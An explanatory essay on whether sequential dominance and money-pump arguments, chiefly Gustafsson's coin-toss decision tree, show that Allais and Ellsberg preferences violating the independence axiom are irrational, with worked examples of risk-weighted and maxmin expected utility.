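# Do Sequential Dominance Arguments Show That Allais and Ellsberg Preferences Are Irrational?

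## The two paradoxes and the axiom they violate

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. A person who follows it assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome of an option, multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. Maurice Allais's *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque* (1953) and Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) each present a small set of choices that many people, including some experts in probability, make in a way that no assignment of utilities and probabilities can reproduce. Both patterns of choice look sensible, but they violate the same part of the theory, the independence axiom.

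Defenders of the axiom have a reply that does not depend on the axiom seeming obvious. They imagine a person with Allais or Ellsberg preferences facing a series of choices, and try to show that her preferences lead her to a course of action that is worse, by her own standards, than another she could have taken. Philosophers call this a sequential dominance argument. A money-pump argument is one in which she ends up paying for something she could have kept for free.

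### Expected utility and its four axioms

The theory starts from a person's preferences, meaning how they rank options all things considered. The options are prospects, which are lists of possible final outcomes with the probability of each. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the person cares about. A ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise is a prospect, and so is $40 in hand, which has only one outcome.

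If a prospect X has outcomes x1, …, xn with probabilities p1, …, pn, and u is the person's utility function, its expected utility is

EU(X) = p1·u(x1) + p2·u(x2) + … + pn·u(xn).

Someone with utilities of 0 for nothing, 0.6 for $40 and 1 for $100 gives the ticket an expected utility of 0.5 and takes the $40, even though the ticket pays $50 on average. The theory therefore allows caution about money, but only the kind that utilities can express, and the Allais paradox depends on that limit.

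Nobody needs to read these utilities off a person's mind. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that one can begin with preferences alone, and that if the preferences satisfy a few conditions then some utility function exists whose expected values match them. In the version that Gustafsson (2020) uses in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, there are four conditions:

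- Completeness: for any two prospects, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, she ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then she prefers some lottery between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other lottery between X and Z. A person who likes two candy bars better than one, but would accept no risk of sudden death, however tiny, to get the second, violates this.
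- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a lottery between X and Z to the same lottery between Y and Z.

Preferences that satisfy all four axioms fix the utility function except for its zero point and unit, which can differ just as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. So we can set the utility of winning nothing at 0 and that of some prize at 1.

An example of Gustafsson's illustrates the idea behind independence. In one offer, a coin toss will send you to either Freedonia or Sylvania. A second offer is the same, except that you also get some travel money if the coin sends you to Freedonia. You like having the money, so you should prefer the second offer. It improves one branch and leaves the other unchanged, and since only one branch will happen, it is hard to see how the Sylvania branch could cancel the improvement.

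Independence comes in several versions, some harder to defend than others. The version that matters most for the two paradoxes is what Gustafsson calls Independence for Constant Prospects. Under this version, changing the part that two options share must not reverse the preference between them. For example, if a weekend at home replaces Sylvania in both of the offers above, you should not suddenly want the Freedonia trip without the money. More formally, let XpU be a lottery that gives X with probability p and U otherwise. If a person prefers XpU to YpU, she must not prefer YpV to XpV.

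### Allais's four gambles

Allais stated his gambles in francs, with prizes of 100 million and 500 million. Later writers use dollars:

| | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| Gamble 3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

The person chooses first between gambles 1 and 2, and then separately between gambles 3 and 4. Many people have the Allais preferences, which means they prefer 1 to 2 and 4 to 3. They might explain that gamble 1 makes them a millionaire for certain, and that gamble 2's one-in-a-hundred chance of getting nothing is a lot to accept when they could avoid it. In the second pair, they will probably get nothing whichever gamble they choose, and an 11% chance of winning feels much the same as a 10% chance, so they prefer the gamble with the five million prize to the one with the one million prize.

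No utility function fits them. If expected utility ranks gamble 1 above gamble 2, then

u(1M) > 0.10·u(5M) + 0.89·u(1M) + 0.01·u(0),

and taking 0.89·u(1M) from both sides leaves

0.11·u(1M) > 0.10·u(5M) + 0.01·u(0).

If it ranks gamble 4 above gamble 3, then

0.10·u(5M) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(1M) + 0.89·u(0),

and taking 0.89·u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10·u(5M) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(1M).

The two results contradict each other, however quickly extra money loses value and however bad it would be to end up with nothing. With u(0) = 0 and u(1M) = 1, both choices depend on whether u(5M) is above or below 1.1. An expected utility maximiser takes gambles 2 and 4 if it is above 1.1, and gambles 1 and 3 if it is below.

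In the table, gambles 1 and 3 differ only in the last column, as do gambles 2 and 4. Both options in the first pair pay $1M in that column, and both options in the second pay nothing. Changing this shared payoff reverses the preference, which violates Independence for Constant Prospects.

Applying the independence axiom requires treating gamble 2 as a two-stage lottery, with an 89% chance of $1M and an 11% chance of a further lottery that pays $5M with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. Philippe Mongin (2019) points out in *The Allais paradox*, a history of the problem, that this relies on a separate principle, under which a two-stage lottery and a one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities count as the same option. The mathematics of the theory usually builds in that principle without comment. A person could keep the Allais preferences by rejecting this principle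 instead of independence.

### Ellsberg's urn

Allais's gambles come with stated probabilities. Ellsberg's bets do not. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion that nobody tells you. Someone draws one ball at random, and the bets pay as follows:

| | Red (30) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
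| Bet 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The black and yellow balls total 60. Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. Bet 1 has exactly a one in three chance of winning, while the chance for bet 2 could be anywhere from zero to two in three. Bet 4 has exactly a two in three chance, while the chance for bet 3 could be anywhere from one in three to certainty. In both cases, these people choose the bet with known chances. Ellsberg used the term "ambiguity" for uncertainty in which the chances themselves are unknown, as in bets 2 and 3.

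This time the trouble lies with the probabilities. Suppose the person has some definite degree of belief in each colour, P(red), P(black) and P(yellow), and would sooner have $100 than nothing. If she ranks bets by expected utility, preferring bet 1 to bet 2 means

P(red) > P(black).

Preferring bet 4 to bet 3 means

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow),

and therefore P(black) > P(red). No probability function satisfies both. The argument does not even use the fact that a third of the balls are red, so it does not help to suppose that she suspects the urn is rigged, as long as she holds one suspicion throughout both choices.

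As in the Allais paradox, the two pairs of bets differ in only one column. Bets 1 and 2 both pay nothing on yellow, while bets 3 and 4 both pay $100 on yellow.

### Savage's sure-thing principle

Ellsberg designed his bets to challenge the theory of the American statistician Leonard Savage, whose book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) extended expected utility theory to cases without given probabilities. In Savage's theory, people choose among acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state the world might be in. Savage derives a person's probabilities from her preferences among acts, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given.

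Savage's counterpart of independence is the sure-thing principle, which he introduced with a story. A businessman is deciding whether to buy a property and thinks the next presidential election matters. He asks himself whether he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, then whether he would if he knew the Republican would, and finds that he would in both cases. So he decides to buy, though he doesn't know who will win.

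In its formal version the principle concerns acts that partly agree. Let f and g be two acts, E an event, and h a third act. Write fEh for the act that gives what f gives if E happens and what h gives if it does not. Then for any f, g, h and k,

the person ranks fEh at least as high as gEh if and only if she ranks fEk at least as high as gEk.

Under the axiom, the preference between two acts does not depend on the states in which they agree. If E is the event that the ball is not yellow, the formula applies directly to Ellsberg's table, so anyone who prefers bet 1 to bet 2 must prefer bet 3 to bet 4. The formula also applies to Allais's gambles if a draw from a hundred numbered tickets determines their outcomes, with ticket 1 assigned to the first column, tickets 2 to 11 to the second, and the rest to the third.

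The businessman compares two acts case by case, whereas the formula above swaps one shared outcome for another. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann 2023) explains how the two are related. Savage left the principle informal and used it to motivate two postulates. The first, P2, is the formula above. The second, P3, says roughly that a preference between two outcomes stays the same whichever event delivers them. Most later writers use "the sure-thing principle" to mean only P2, and this report does the same. For complete and transitive preferences, P2 is equivalent to a rule much like the businessman's. The rule divides the possibilities into events. If, for each event, you would rank f at least as high as g when the two differed only there, then you must rank f at least as high as g overall. A person with Ellsberg preferences therefore has to give up some of the businessman's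 reasoning, which most people readily accept. This is a real drawback, but a smaller one than it sounds, because she can still accept the simpler rule that an act is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state.

The sure-thing principle and independence are closely related, but Mongin insists that they are not mathematically equivalent and that the first generation of decision theorists tended to conflate them. Allais did so too when he directed his paradox at Savage's principle, although his gambles have stated probabilities and so bear primarily on the independence axiom. The sure-thing principle applies directly to Ellsberg's urn, but independence is stated for lotteries with a probability p, and the probability of drawing a ball that is not yellow is unknown. Gustafsson lets p stand for that unknown probability. On that reading, the Ellsberg preferences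 violate Independence for Constant Prospects, just as the Allais preferences do.

### Why reasonable violators matter

If the two paradoxes showed only that people often fail to maximise expected utility, a believer in the theory could still hold that rational people maximise it, just as people's mistakes in long division are no reason to revise arithmetic. Since about the late 1970s, many economists have read the Allais paradox in this purely descriptive way, as evidence against a theory of how people behave.

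Allais, however, was concerned with the rational man and not the real man. Mongin went back to the 1952 Paris conference, where Allais and his French colleagues argued with Savage and the economist Paul Samuelson, and found that the quarrel was mainly about how one ought to choose. Allais thought that very prudent people who understood probability perfectly well would pick gambles 1 and 4. Ellsberg made a similar claim about his urn. He held that in choices like these, many sensible people break Savage's postulates in a deliberate and orderly way and have no wish to obey them. Both men saw these as considered choices, not slips that people correct once somebody points them out.

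The patterns therefore serve as counterexamples to independence. If it is rationally permissible to prefer gamble 1 to 2 and 4 to 3, then the axiom, which forbids this combination, is not a requirement of rationality, and expected utility theory loses one of the four axioms that support it as an account of how we ought to choose. Gustafsson thinks independence survives, but he treats this as the main objection to it. The Freedonia example makes independence look undeniable, while gamble 1 makes violating it look sensible. Someone who has both intuitions cannot settle the matter by appealing to either, so an argument from other premises would be useful.

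### Two theories that permit the patterns

The patterns are harder to dismiss because theorists have written down rules that the violators could be following.

The rule that philosophers discuss most for the Allais preferences is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory. A review of her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three possible responses to the paradox: reject expected utility theory (as Buchak does), call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the options so that the conflict disappears.

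The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) illustrates her motive with two people who both prefer one cup of coffee to a coin toss between no cups and two. One of them cannot tolerate more than one cup, so the second is worth nothing to her. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first, but she wants a guaranteed minimum and would give it up only for a chance at something very valuable. Expected utility theory can describe her preference only by treating her like the first person, with a utility for coffee that levels off. This has odd consequences when the stakes grow. The encyclopedia reports a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin that an expected utility maximiser who would, at every level of wealth, refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum.

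Buchak's rule begins from another way of writing expected utility, which a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), sets out. Put the outcomes in order from worst to best, with utilities u1, u2, u3 and so on. Start with the worst, which you are sure to get at least. Then add each step up, multiplied by the probability of getting at least that far:

EU = u1 + P(at least outcome 2)·(u2 − u1) + P(at least outcome 3)·(u3 − u2) + …

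This is the old formula rearranged. Risk-weighted expected utility puts a function r around each of the probabilities:

REU = u1 + r(P(at least outcome 2))·(u2 − u1) + r(P(at least outcome 3))·(u3 − u2) + …

The function r represents how much a chance of doing better counts for this person. It is 0 for an impossibility and 1 for a certainty, and it never falls as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the person maximizes expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of the improvement, and the person is cautious like the second coffee drinker.

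Take r(p) = p², with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for $0, $1M and $5M. Gamble 2 then has a value of 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, since the chance of at least $1M is 99% and the chance of $5M is 10%. The full set is:

| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble 2 | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The last column yields the Allais preferences. Going from gamble 1 to gamble 2 lowers the chance of getting at least $1M from 100% to 99%, which reduces the gamble's value by 0.0199 once we square the chances. Going from gamble 3 to gamble 4 also lowers that chance by one percentage point, from 11% to 10%, but this reduces the value by only 0.0021. Both changes add a 10% chance of getting $5M instead of $1M, which is worth 0.01. This gain is smaller than the loss in the first pair but larger than the loss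 in the second, so gamble 1 is preferred to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3. With this r, any utility for $5M between 1.21 and 2.99 gives the same pattern.

For the Ellsberg preferences the best-known rule is maxmin expected utility. The person does not settle on one probability function. She keeps a whole set Q of them, all those that fit her evidence, works out the expected utility of an act f under each, and values the act by the lowest figure:

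MEU(f) = the minimum, over all P in Q, of EU(f) calculated with P.

In the urn, Q contains every function that gives red a probability of 1/3 and divides the remaining 2/3 between black and yellow in some way. If we count utility in dollars, the bets come out like this:

| | Range of expected values over Q | Maxmin value |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Bet 2 | 0 to 66.7 | 0 |
| Bet 3 | 33.3 to 100 | 33.3 |
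| Bet 4 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The worst case for bet 2 is an urn without black balls, and the worst case for bet 3 is an urn without yellow ones. The person values each bet by its own worst case, so she doesn't base both values on a single opinion about the urn, and she thereby avoids the contradiction between the two inequalities.

Maxmin is very pessimistic. It gives bet 2 the value 0, the same as no bet at all, even though bet 2 might win and can't lose money. A less pessimistic rule can also produce Ellsberg's pattern. Ellsberg's own rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, takes a weighted average of the maxmin value and the expected value under the person's best estimate. If her best estimate is that black and yellow are equally common, and she gives the two parts equal weight, bet 2 is worth 16.7 and bet 3 is worth 50, so she still prefers bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to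 bet 3. With that estimate, she has these preferences unless she is completely confident in it and so gives the maxmin value no weight. Maxmin is still the simplest rule to calculate with, and it permits the pattern because of a feature that Ellsberg's rule shares.

Neither theory accommodates both patterns of preference. Risk-weighted expected utility, in the form given here, uses a single probability function, and since r never falls as probability rises, a preference for bet 1 over bet 2 still requires red to be more probable than black. Maxmin reduces to ordinary expected utility when the probabilities are known, as they are in Allais's gambles. An argument against one pattern therefore may not apply to the other.

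### Trees, plans and three kinds of chooser

Each choice so far is made all at once. Sequential dominance arguments spread choices over time, and theorists draw these as decision trees. A tree has choice nodes, where the person chooses, and chance nodes, where an event determines what comes next or she learns how an event turned out. A plan specifies what to choose at every choice node she can still reach. A plan and the chances along the way together determine a prospect, so she can rank plans just as she ranks gambles.

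Here is a small tree for a person with the risk-weighted values above. Numbers in square brackets mark choice nodes.

```
[1] -- lock in --> $1M, less a small fee
 |
 +---- wait -----> chance -- 89% --> $1M
                     |
                     +------ 11% --> [2] -- safe ---> $1M
                                      |
                                      +---- risky --> $5M (10/11) or $0 (1/11)
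```

At node 1 she can lock in a payment of one million for certain, less a fee. Suppose the fee brings the value of that option down from 1 to 0.995. Or she can wait. If she waits, she has an 89% chance of receiving a million with nothing more to decide, and an 11% chance of arriving at node 2, where she chooses between a million and a lottery. She has three plans:

| Plan | Prospect | Value to her at node 1 |
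|---|---|---|
| Lock in | $1M less the fee, for certain | 0.995 |
| Wait, then safe | Gamble 1 | 1 |
| Wait, then risky | Gamble 2 | 0.9901 |

So at node 1 her preferred plan is to wait and then choose the safe option. If she reaches node 2, the safe option is still worth 1, but the lottery now pays $5M with probability 10/11, so its value is (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. She then prefers the lottery, which she planned at node 1 to avoid.

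What she does about this depends on what kind of chooser she is, and *Money-Pump Arguments* gives definitions of the main kinds.

A naive chooser looks over the available plans, picks the one with the best prospect and sets out on it, without asking whether she will depart from it later. In this tree she waits, meaning to play safe. If she reaches node 2 she looks again, finds the lottery better and takes it. The course she actually follows is gamble 2, the worst of the three by her ranking at node 1. (She is not the most short-sighted chooser imaginable. A myopic one treats each choice as if it were the only one she would ever make, and does not think about plans at all.)

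A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will choose later and takes it into account now. She reasons by backward induction, working out what she would do at the last choice node and treating that as settled when she considers the node before. She sees that she would take the lottery at node 2, so waiting amounts to choosing gamble 2, which has a value of 0.9901. Locking in has a value of 0.995, so she locks in and pays the fee.

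A resolute chooser adopts the plan she likes best and keeps to it, even where she would choose differently without it. She waits and takes the safe option at node 2 if she gets there, so she gets gamble 1 without paying anything.

An expected utility maximiser with the same three utilities waits and then takes the lottery, whether she is naive, sophisticated or resolute. At node 2, the lottery is worth 20/11 (about 1.82) to her and the safe option is worth 1. At node 1, the risky plan beats the safe one by 0.09, which is 11% of the difference at node 2, because she has an 11% chance of reaching that node. Multiplying the difference by a positive probability cannot change its sign, so she prefers the risky option at both nodes.

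With the Allais preferences, the three choosers act differently. The sophisticated chooser pays a fee for a million that she could have had without one if she could have trusted herself to follow through at node 2. The resolute chooser avoids the fee, but she must turn down an option worth 1.65 to her at node 2 for one worth 1.

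## The sequential dominance argument against Allais preferences

In the lock-in tree, the sophisticated chooser pays a fee because she expects to take the lottery at node 2. In Gustafsson's argument against the Allais preferences, by contrast, the agent makes only one choice. After a coin toss, she chooses between two of Allais's gambles, one of them slightly worsened. Naive and sophisticated choosers act alike because there is no later choice to foresee. An agent with Allais preferences still follows a plan that she ranks below another available plan.

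### How the Allais preferences violate the axiom

The argument is for Independence for Constant Prospects, which forbids reversing a preference by changing the part that two options share. (*Money-Pump Arguments* renames the condition Independence for Constant Outcomes, because some writers use "constant prospect" for a prospect with only one possible outcome.) To see that the Allais preferences violate it, cut each gamble into an 11% part and an 89% part. Four pieces are enough:

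- A: $1M for certain
- B: a 10/11 chance of $5M, otherwise nothing
- C: $1M for certain, the same as A
- D: nothing for certain

Let p = 11/100. ApC, an 11% chance of A and an 89% chance of C, is gamble 1. BpC gives $5M with probability 11/100 × 10/11 = 10%, nothing with probability 11/100 × 1/11 = 1%, and $1M with the remaining 89%, so it is gamble 2. Similarly, ApD is gamble 3 and BpD is gamble 4.

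A person with Allais preferences therefore prefers ApC to BpC, and BpD to ApD. Putting D in place of C has reversed her preference, which the axiom forbids. (Equating BpC with gamble 2 relies on the separate principle about two-stage lotteries that Mongin pointed out.)

### The tree in dollars

A fair coin determines which of two choices the agent faces. On heads, she chooses between gamble 1 with $1 taken off every payoff and gamble 2 as it stands. On tails, she chooses between gamble 4 with $1 taken off every payoff and gamble 3 as it stands.

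```
        heads (1/2)
coin ----------------> [1] -- up ----> Gamble 1 less $1
 |                      |
 |                      +---- down --> Gamble 2
 |
 |      tails (1/2)
 +-------------------> [2] -- up ----> Gamble 4 less $1
                        |
                        +---- down --> Gamble 3
```

Suppose she prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 by enough that a dollar does not change her mind. Then on heads she goes up. Suppose the same of gamble 4 and gamble 3, and she goes up on tails too. To find what this plan gives her overall, take half of each gamble's probabilities and add:

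| | Up at both nodes | Down at both nodes |
|---|---|---|
| $5M | ½ × 0% + ½ × 10% = 5% | ½ × 10% + ½ × 0% = 5% |
| $1M | ½ × 100% + ½ × 0% = 50% | ½ × 89% + ½ × 11% = 50% |
| Nothing | ½ × 0% + ½ × 90% = 45% | ½ × 1% + ½ × 89% = 45% |
| Deduction | $1 from every payoff | none |

The odds are exactly the same, but going up at both nodes costs a dollar.

The argument doesn't depend on Allais's numbers. An agent who goes up at both nodes gets A or C on heads and B or D on tails (each less $1). An agent who goes down at both gets B or C on heads and A or D on tails. Either way, A and B each have a probability of p/2, which is 5.5% here, while C and D each have a probability of (1 − p)/2, or 44.5%. So Gustafsson can build the same kind of tree against any violation of the axiom, including the Ellsberg preferences.

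She also has two mixed plans. Risk-weighted expected utility, with the same r and the same utilities as in the previous section, ranks all four from the point of view of someone waiting for the toss:

| On heads | On tails | $5M | $1M | Nothing | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 less $1 | Gamble 3 | 0% | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0.3080 |
| Gamble 2 | Gamble 4 less $1 | 10% | 44.5% | 45.5% | 0.3070 |
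| Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | 5% | 50% | 45% | 0.3050 |
| Gamble 1 less $1 | Gamble 4 less $1 | 5% | 50% | 45% | just under 0.3050 |

(The effect of a dollar is too small to show in the first two rows.) The plan she will follow comes last. Before the toss, she would most like to take gamble 1 on heads and gamble 3 on tails, but if the coin lands tails, she will want gamble 4.

An expected utility maximiser pays the dollar on at most one side of the coin. If her utility for $5M is clearly above 1.1, she takes gamble 2 on heads and pays $1 for gamble 4 on tails. She gets something for her dollar, because no other plan in the tree gives her the same odds for less.

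### The four premises

The arithmetic alone does not make anybody irrational. To reach that conclusion, Gustafsson assumes four requirements of rationality.

Continuity of Strict Preference says that if you prefer X to Y, you prefer it by some margin. More exactly, you still prefer some version of X in which each final outcome is replaced by an equally likely but less preferred one. The argument needs this premise to get the soured gambles. Without them, the two plans would give the same odds at the same price, and the agent would lose nothing. In the risk-weighted example, gamble 1 beats gamble 2 by 0.0099 and gamble 4 beats gamble 3 by 0.0079, so the agent would easily keep both preferences if the preferred gambles paid a dollar less. For an agent with narrower margins, the reduction might be a cent instead.

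Despite its name, the premise is separate from the Continuity axiom of expected utility theory. It concerns slightly worse outcomes, whereas the axiom concerns small changes in probability. Agents who care only about discrete things, such as money in the smallest denomination, pose a difficulty because they may have no smaller amount to give up. For them, *Money-Pump Arguments* replaces the certain payment with some chance of having to pay. The agent then only risks a loss, but she still gets nothing in return.

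According to the Principle of Prospect Guidance, a rational agent does not follow one available plan when she prefers the prospect of following another. The principle applies at her current node and at every node she could still reach. A plan is available if she can follow it intentionally. She follows it if she would make the choice it specifies at each node, were she to reach it. So if the coin lands heads, she has still followed the plan of going up at both nodes, provided she would have gone up on tails.

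The argument compares the two plans using the Weak Principle of Equiprobable Dominance. This principle requires you to prefer one prospect to another if you can pair off their outcomes so that each outcome of the first is preferred to an equally likely outcome of the second. Going down at both nodes gives a 50% chance of $1M, which pairs with the 50% chance of $999,999 from going up at both. The other payoffs pair up in the same way, so the agent must prefer going down at both nodes to going up at both.

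These premises put her in an impossible position. On heads, Prospect Guidance rules out gamble 2, because she prefers the soured gamble 1. On tails it rules out gamble 3, because she prefers the soured gamble 4. So she would have to go up at both nodes. But before the toss, Prospect Guidance rules out exactly that plan, because she prefers the plan of going down at both. Whatever she does, she violates the principle at some node. (A resolute chooser who planned to take gamble 3 on tails, and then takes it, violates the principle at node 2 and would say that she is right to.)

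Gustafsson defends Prospect Guidance on the grounds that someone who violates it is freely acting against her own interests. He concedes that the principle may need a restriction, because when there are infinitely many options, every option may be worse than some other, and then even an expected utility maximiser cannot comply. Limiting the principle to cases with finitely many options solves this, and it still applies to the coin tree, which has only four plans.

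The argument so far concerns an agent in an unusual decision tree that she will probably never encounter. The Principle of Preferential Invulnerability extends the conclusion to everyone who has the Allais preferences. Under this principle, rational preferences cannot force you to violate a requirement of rationality in any possible situation. The Allais preferences force a violation in the coin tree, so they are irrational even in a person who only ever chooses between gambles 1 and 2. A critic may ask why a loss that will never happen should count against preferences that otherwise suit the person who has them.

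### Whether the dominance premise begs the question

Defenders of the Allais preferences have reason to examine the dominance premise closely, because it is about how to rank risky prospects, which is what the dispute is about. If the premise already implied, for example, that gamble 2 was at least as good as gamble 1, the argument would be worthless.

The dominance premise is compatible with any preference between gambles 1 and 2, and with any preference between gambles 3 and 4. Gamble 1 has the better chance of paying at least $1M, but only gamble 2 can pay $5M, so there is no way to pair their outcomes so that one gamble does better in every pair. The same is true of gambles 3 and 4.

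Gustafsson also argues that even a very cautious person should accept this dominance principle. Caution can justify giving up some money for a smaller chance of a bad result, but a dominated prospect doesn't reduce that chance. For every bad outcome of the better prospect, the dominated one has an equally likely outcome that is worse. He points out that Buchak, who defends the Allais preferences, accepts a stronger principle, stochastic dominance. This requires you to prefer a prospect that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a better chance of reaching some level. Her formula satisfies this principle in the example, because taking a dollar off every payoff lowers every utility and therefore the risk-weighted value, whatever the shape of r.

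The premise does assume that only the odds matter, and not which outcome comes with which event. This matters because the Allais chooser does not lose a dollar whatever happens. Suppose that a draw from a hundred numbered tickets settles the gambles, as in the previous section. The table compares her result with the result of going down at both nodes:

| Coin and ticket | Probability | Up at both nodes | Down at both nodes |
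|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, ticket 1 | 0.5% | $999,999 | $0 |
| Heads, tickets 2–11 | 5% | $999,999 | $5M |
| Heads, tickets 12–100 | 44.5% | $999,999 | $1M |
| Tails, ticket 1 | 0.5% | −$1 | $1M |
| Tails, tickets 2–11 | 5% | $4,999,999 | $1M |
| Tails, tickets 12–100 | 44.5% | −$1 | $0 |

In 89% of cases she is exactly a dollar worse off, in 5.5% she loses much more, and in the other 5.5% she comes out far ahead. Her plan is worse because the large gains and losses cancel out when we compare only the probabilities of outcomes, leaving just the lost dollar. Someone who holds only that an option is worse when it is worse in every state could accept the whole table and deny that she has made a mistake. Buchak cannot give this reply, because her theory also values a prospect only by its outcomes and their probabilities. The reply would also be odd for most people with Allais preferences, since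 they were attracted to the gambles as lists of odds.

### Adding a choice before the coin toss

It is odd to criticise the agent's plan at the coin toss, because she isn't choosing anything then. Gustafsson answers that plans cover future choices as well as present ones, and the agent has a choice coming up. To address any remaining worry, he adds a choice at the beginning between entering the coin tree and taking the dominated prospect immediately. That prospect is a 50% chance of $1M, a 5% chance of $5M and a 45% chance of nothing, with $1 subtracted from every outcome.

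Now she does choose between plans at the start. If she takes the prospect on offer, she loses the dollar. If she enters the tree instead, she will pick the soured gamble however the coin lands, which gives her the same odds, less the same dollar. Yet she also has the plan of entering and then going down at both nodes, which would give her those odds without losing the dollar. So the objection about chance nodes is not enough to defend her preferences.

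In the paper, Gustafsson calls the coin tree a money pump if what the agent gives up is money. He drops the label in his book, *Money-Pump Arguments*, which requires that the agent end up worse off in every state than if she had refused all offers. The ticket table shows that the coin tree doesn't meet this standard, so he rearranges the tree to meet it. In one possible version with dollar amounts, the agent starts with gamble 2 if the coin lands heads and gamble 3 if it lands tails. Before the toss, she can pay $1 to lock in this arrangement. If she declines, then after the toss she can pay $2 to swap gamble 2 for gamble 1 if the coin landed heads, or gamble 3 for gamble 4 if it landed tails.

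Suppose her preferences are strong enough that she would still swap if it cost her $2. Then she knows she would swap on either side, which would give her the familiar odds less $2. Fixing the arrangement gives her the same odds less $1. So she pays the dollar and gets the arrangement she already had. This time she is a dollar worse off in every state than if she had refused every offer.

In this version she pays only because she expects to swap later, so the argument has to assume that she predicts her later choice, which the coin-first tree did not require. It also still uses the dominance premise, now to rank the odds less $1 above the odds less $2. One might object that she could never have kept her dollar, because before the toss she cannot make her later self refuse the swap. *Money-Pump Arguments* answers the same objection to a money pump against cyclic preferences (preferring A to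 B, B to C and C to A). Its answer is that paying at the first node may be sensible given the agent's preferences, but the argument is meant to show that those preferences are irrational, and they are the reason she cannot count on following the free plan.

### Raiffa's coin and Hammond's trees

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa used a coin toss to argue against Ellsberg as early as 1961, in a comment on Ellsberg's paper. Ellsberg had also described a choice between two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls, the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the known urn. Raiffa pointed out that they could bet on the unknown urn and toss a coin to choose the colour. If that urn holds k red balls, their chance of winning is ½ × k/100 + ½ × (100 − k)/100, which is one half whatever k is, the same as with the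 known urn.

Raiffa's 1961 argument is clever, but it has two weaknesses. Ellsberg had noted that he never invited people to choose both the colour and the urn. And a person who slightly favours red has to bet on black if the coin lands that way. Gustafsson's tree avoids both problems, because the coin only determines which choice the agent faces, and she then picks whatever she prefers. He also notes that Raiffa's 1961 reasoning, though similar to his own, involves no violation of dominance. He presents his tree as a generalisation of another of Raiffa's arguments, from *Decision Analysis* (1968). His version covers any prospects A, B, C and D and any probability p, and he states the premises separately, so that a critic can say which one she rejects.

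The economist Peter Hammond took a different route in 1988. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, summarises the result. He starts from behaviour in decision trees, without assuming that the agent has preferences, and imposes three axioms:

- Unrestricted domain: the agent has some acceptable behaviour for every possible finite decision tree.
- Consistency: what she may do at a node is the same whether we regard the node as part of a larger tree or as the start of its own smaller tree.
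- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same probability distributions over consequences available, her behaviour must lead to the same selection from them.

Hammond proves from these axioms that the agent behaves as if she had a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. Adding a continuity axiom yields expected utility theory.

Two small trees show how consequentialism and consistency imply independence. In one, the agent chooses directly between ApC and BpC. In the other, chance moves first, giving her C with probability 1 − p and taking her with probability p to a node where she chooses between A and B. Both trees offer the same two distributions, so by consequentialism she must end up with the same one in each. By consistency, her choice at the later node must match the choice she would make if offered only A and B. So she chooses ApC over BpC exactly when she chooses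 A over B. Since C could be anything, the same holds for ApD and BpD, which rules out the Allais pattern.

The argument depends mainly on the third axiom, which is a demanding assumption for someone with Allais preferences. The agent from the lock-in tree would choose gamble 1 over gamble 2 directly, yet she takes the lottery at node 2. This alone makes her irrational under Hammond's axiom, because she lets the structure of the tree affect her choice. She can reply that she never agreed that the structure shouldn't matter. Hammond defends the axiom by saying that anything relevant to the decision can go into the description of the consequences. He admits that this approach can make consequentialism a tautology, and would rather people argued about which consequences to include.

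In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010), Katie Steele criticises Hammond's argument and offers a related one that she claims achieves his aims better. Her argument is in the style of a diachronic Dutch book, a series of bets over time on which the agent is sure to lose. She acknowledges that some philosophers deny that sure losses matter. Hammond published a successor to his argument in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), which again uses an unrestricted domain of finite trees.

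Gustafsson's approach is closer to Steele's than to Hammond's 1988 axioms. He uses a dominance principle that Buchak already accepts to try to show that the Allais chooser does worse by her own ranking. He does not ask her to agree that the shape of a decision tree is irrelevant.

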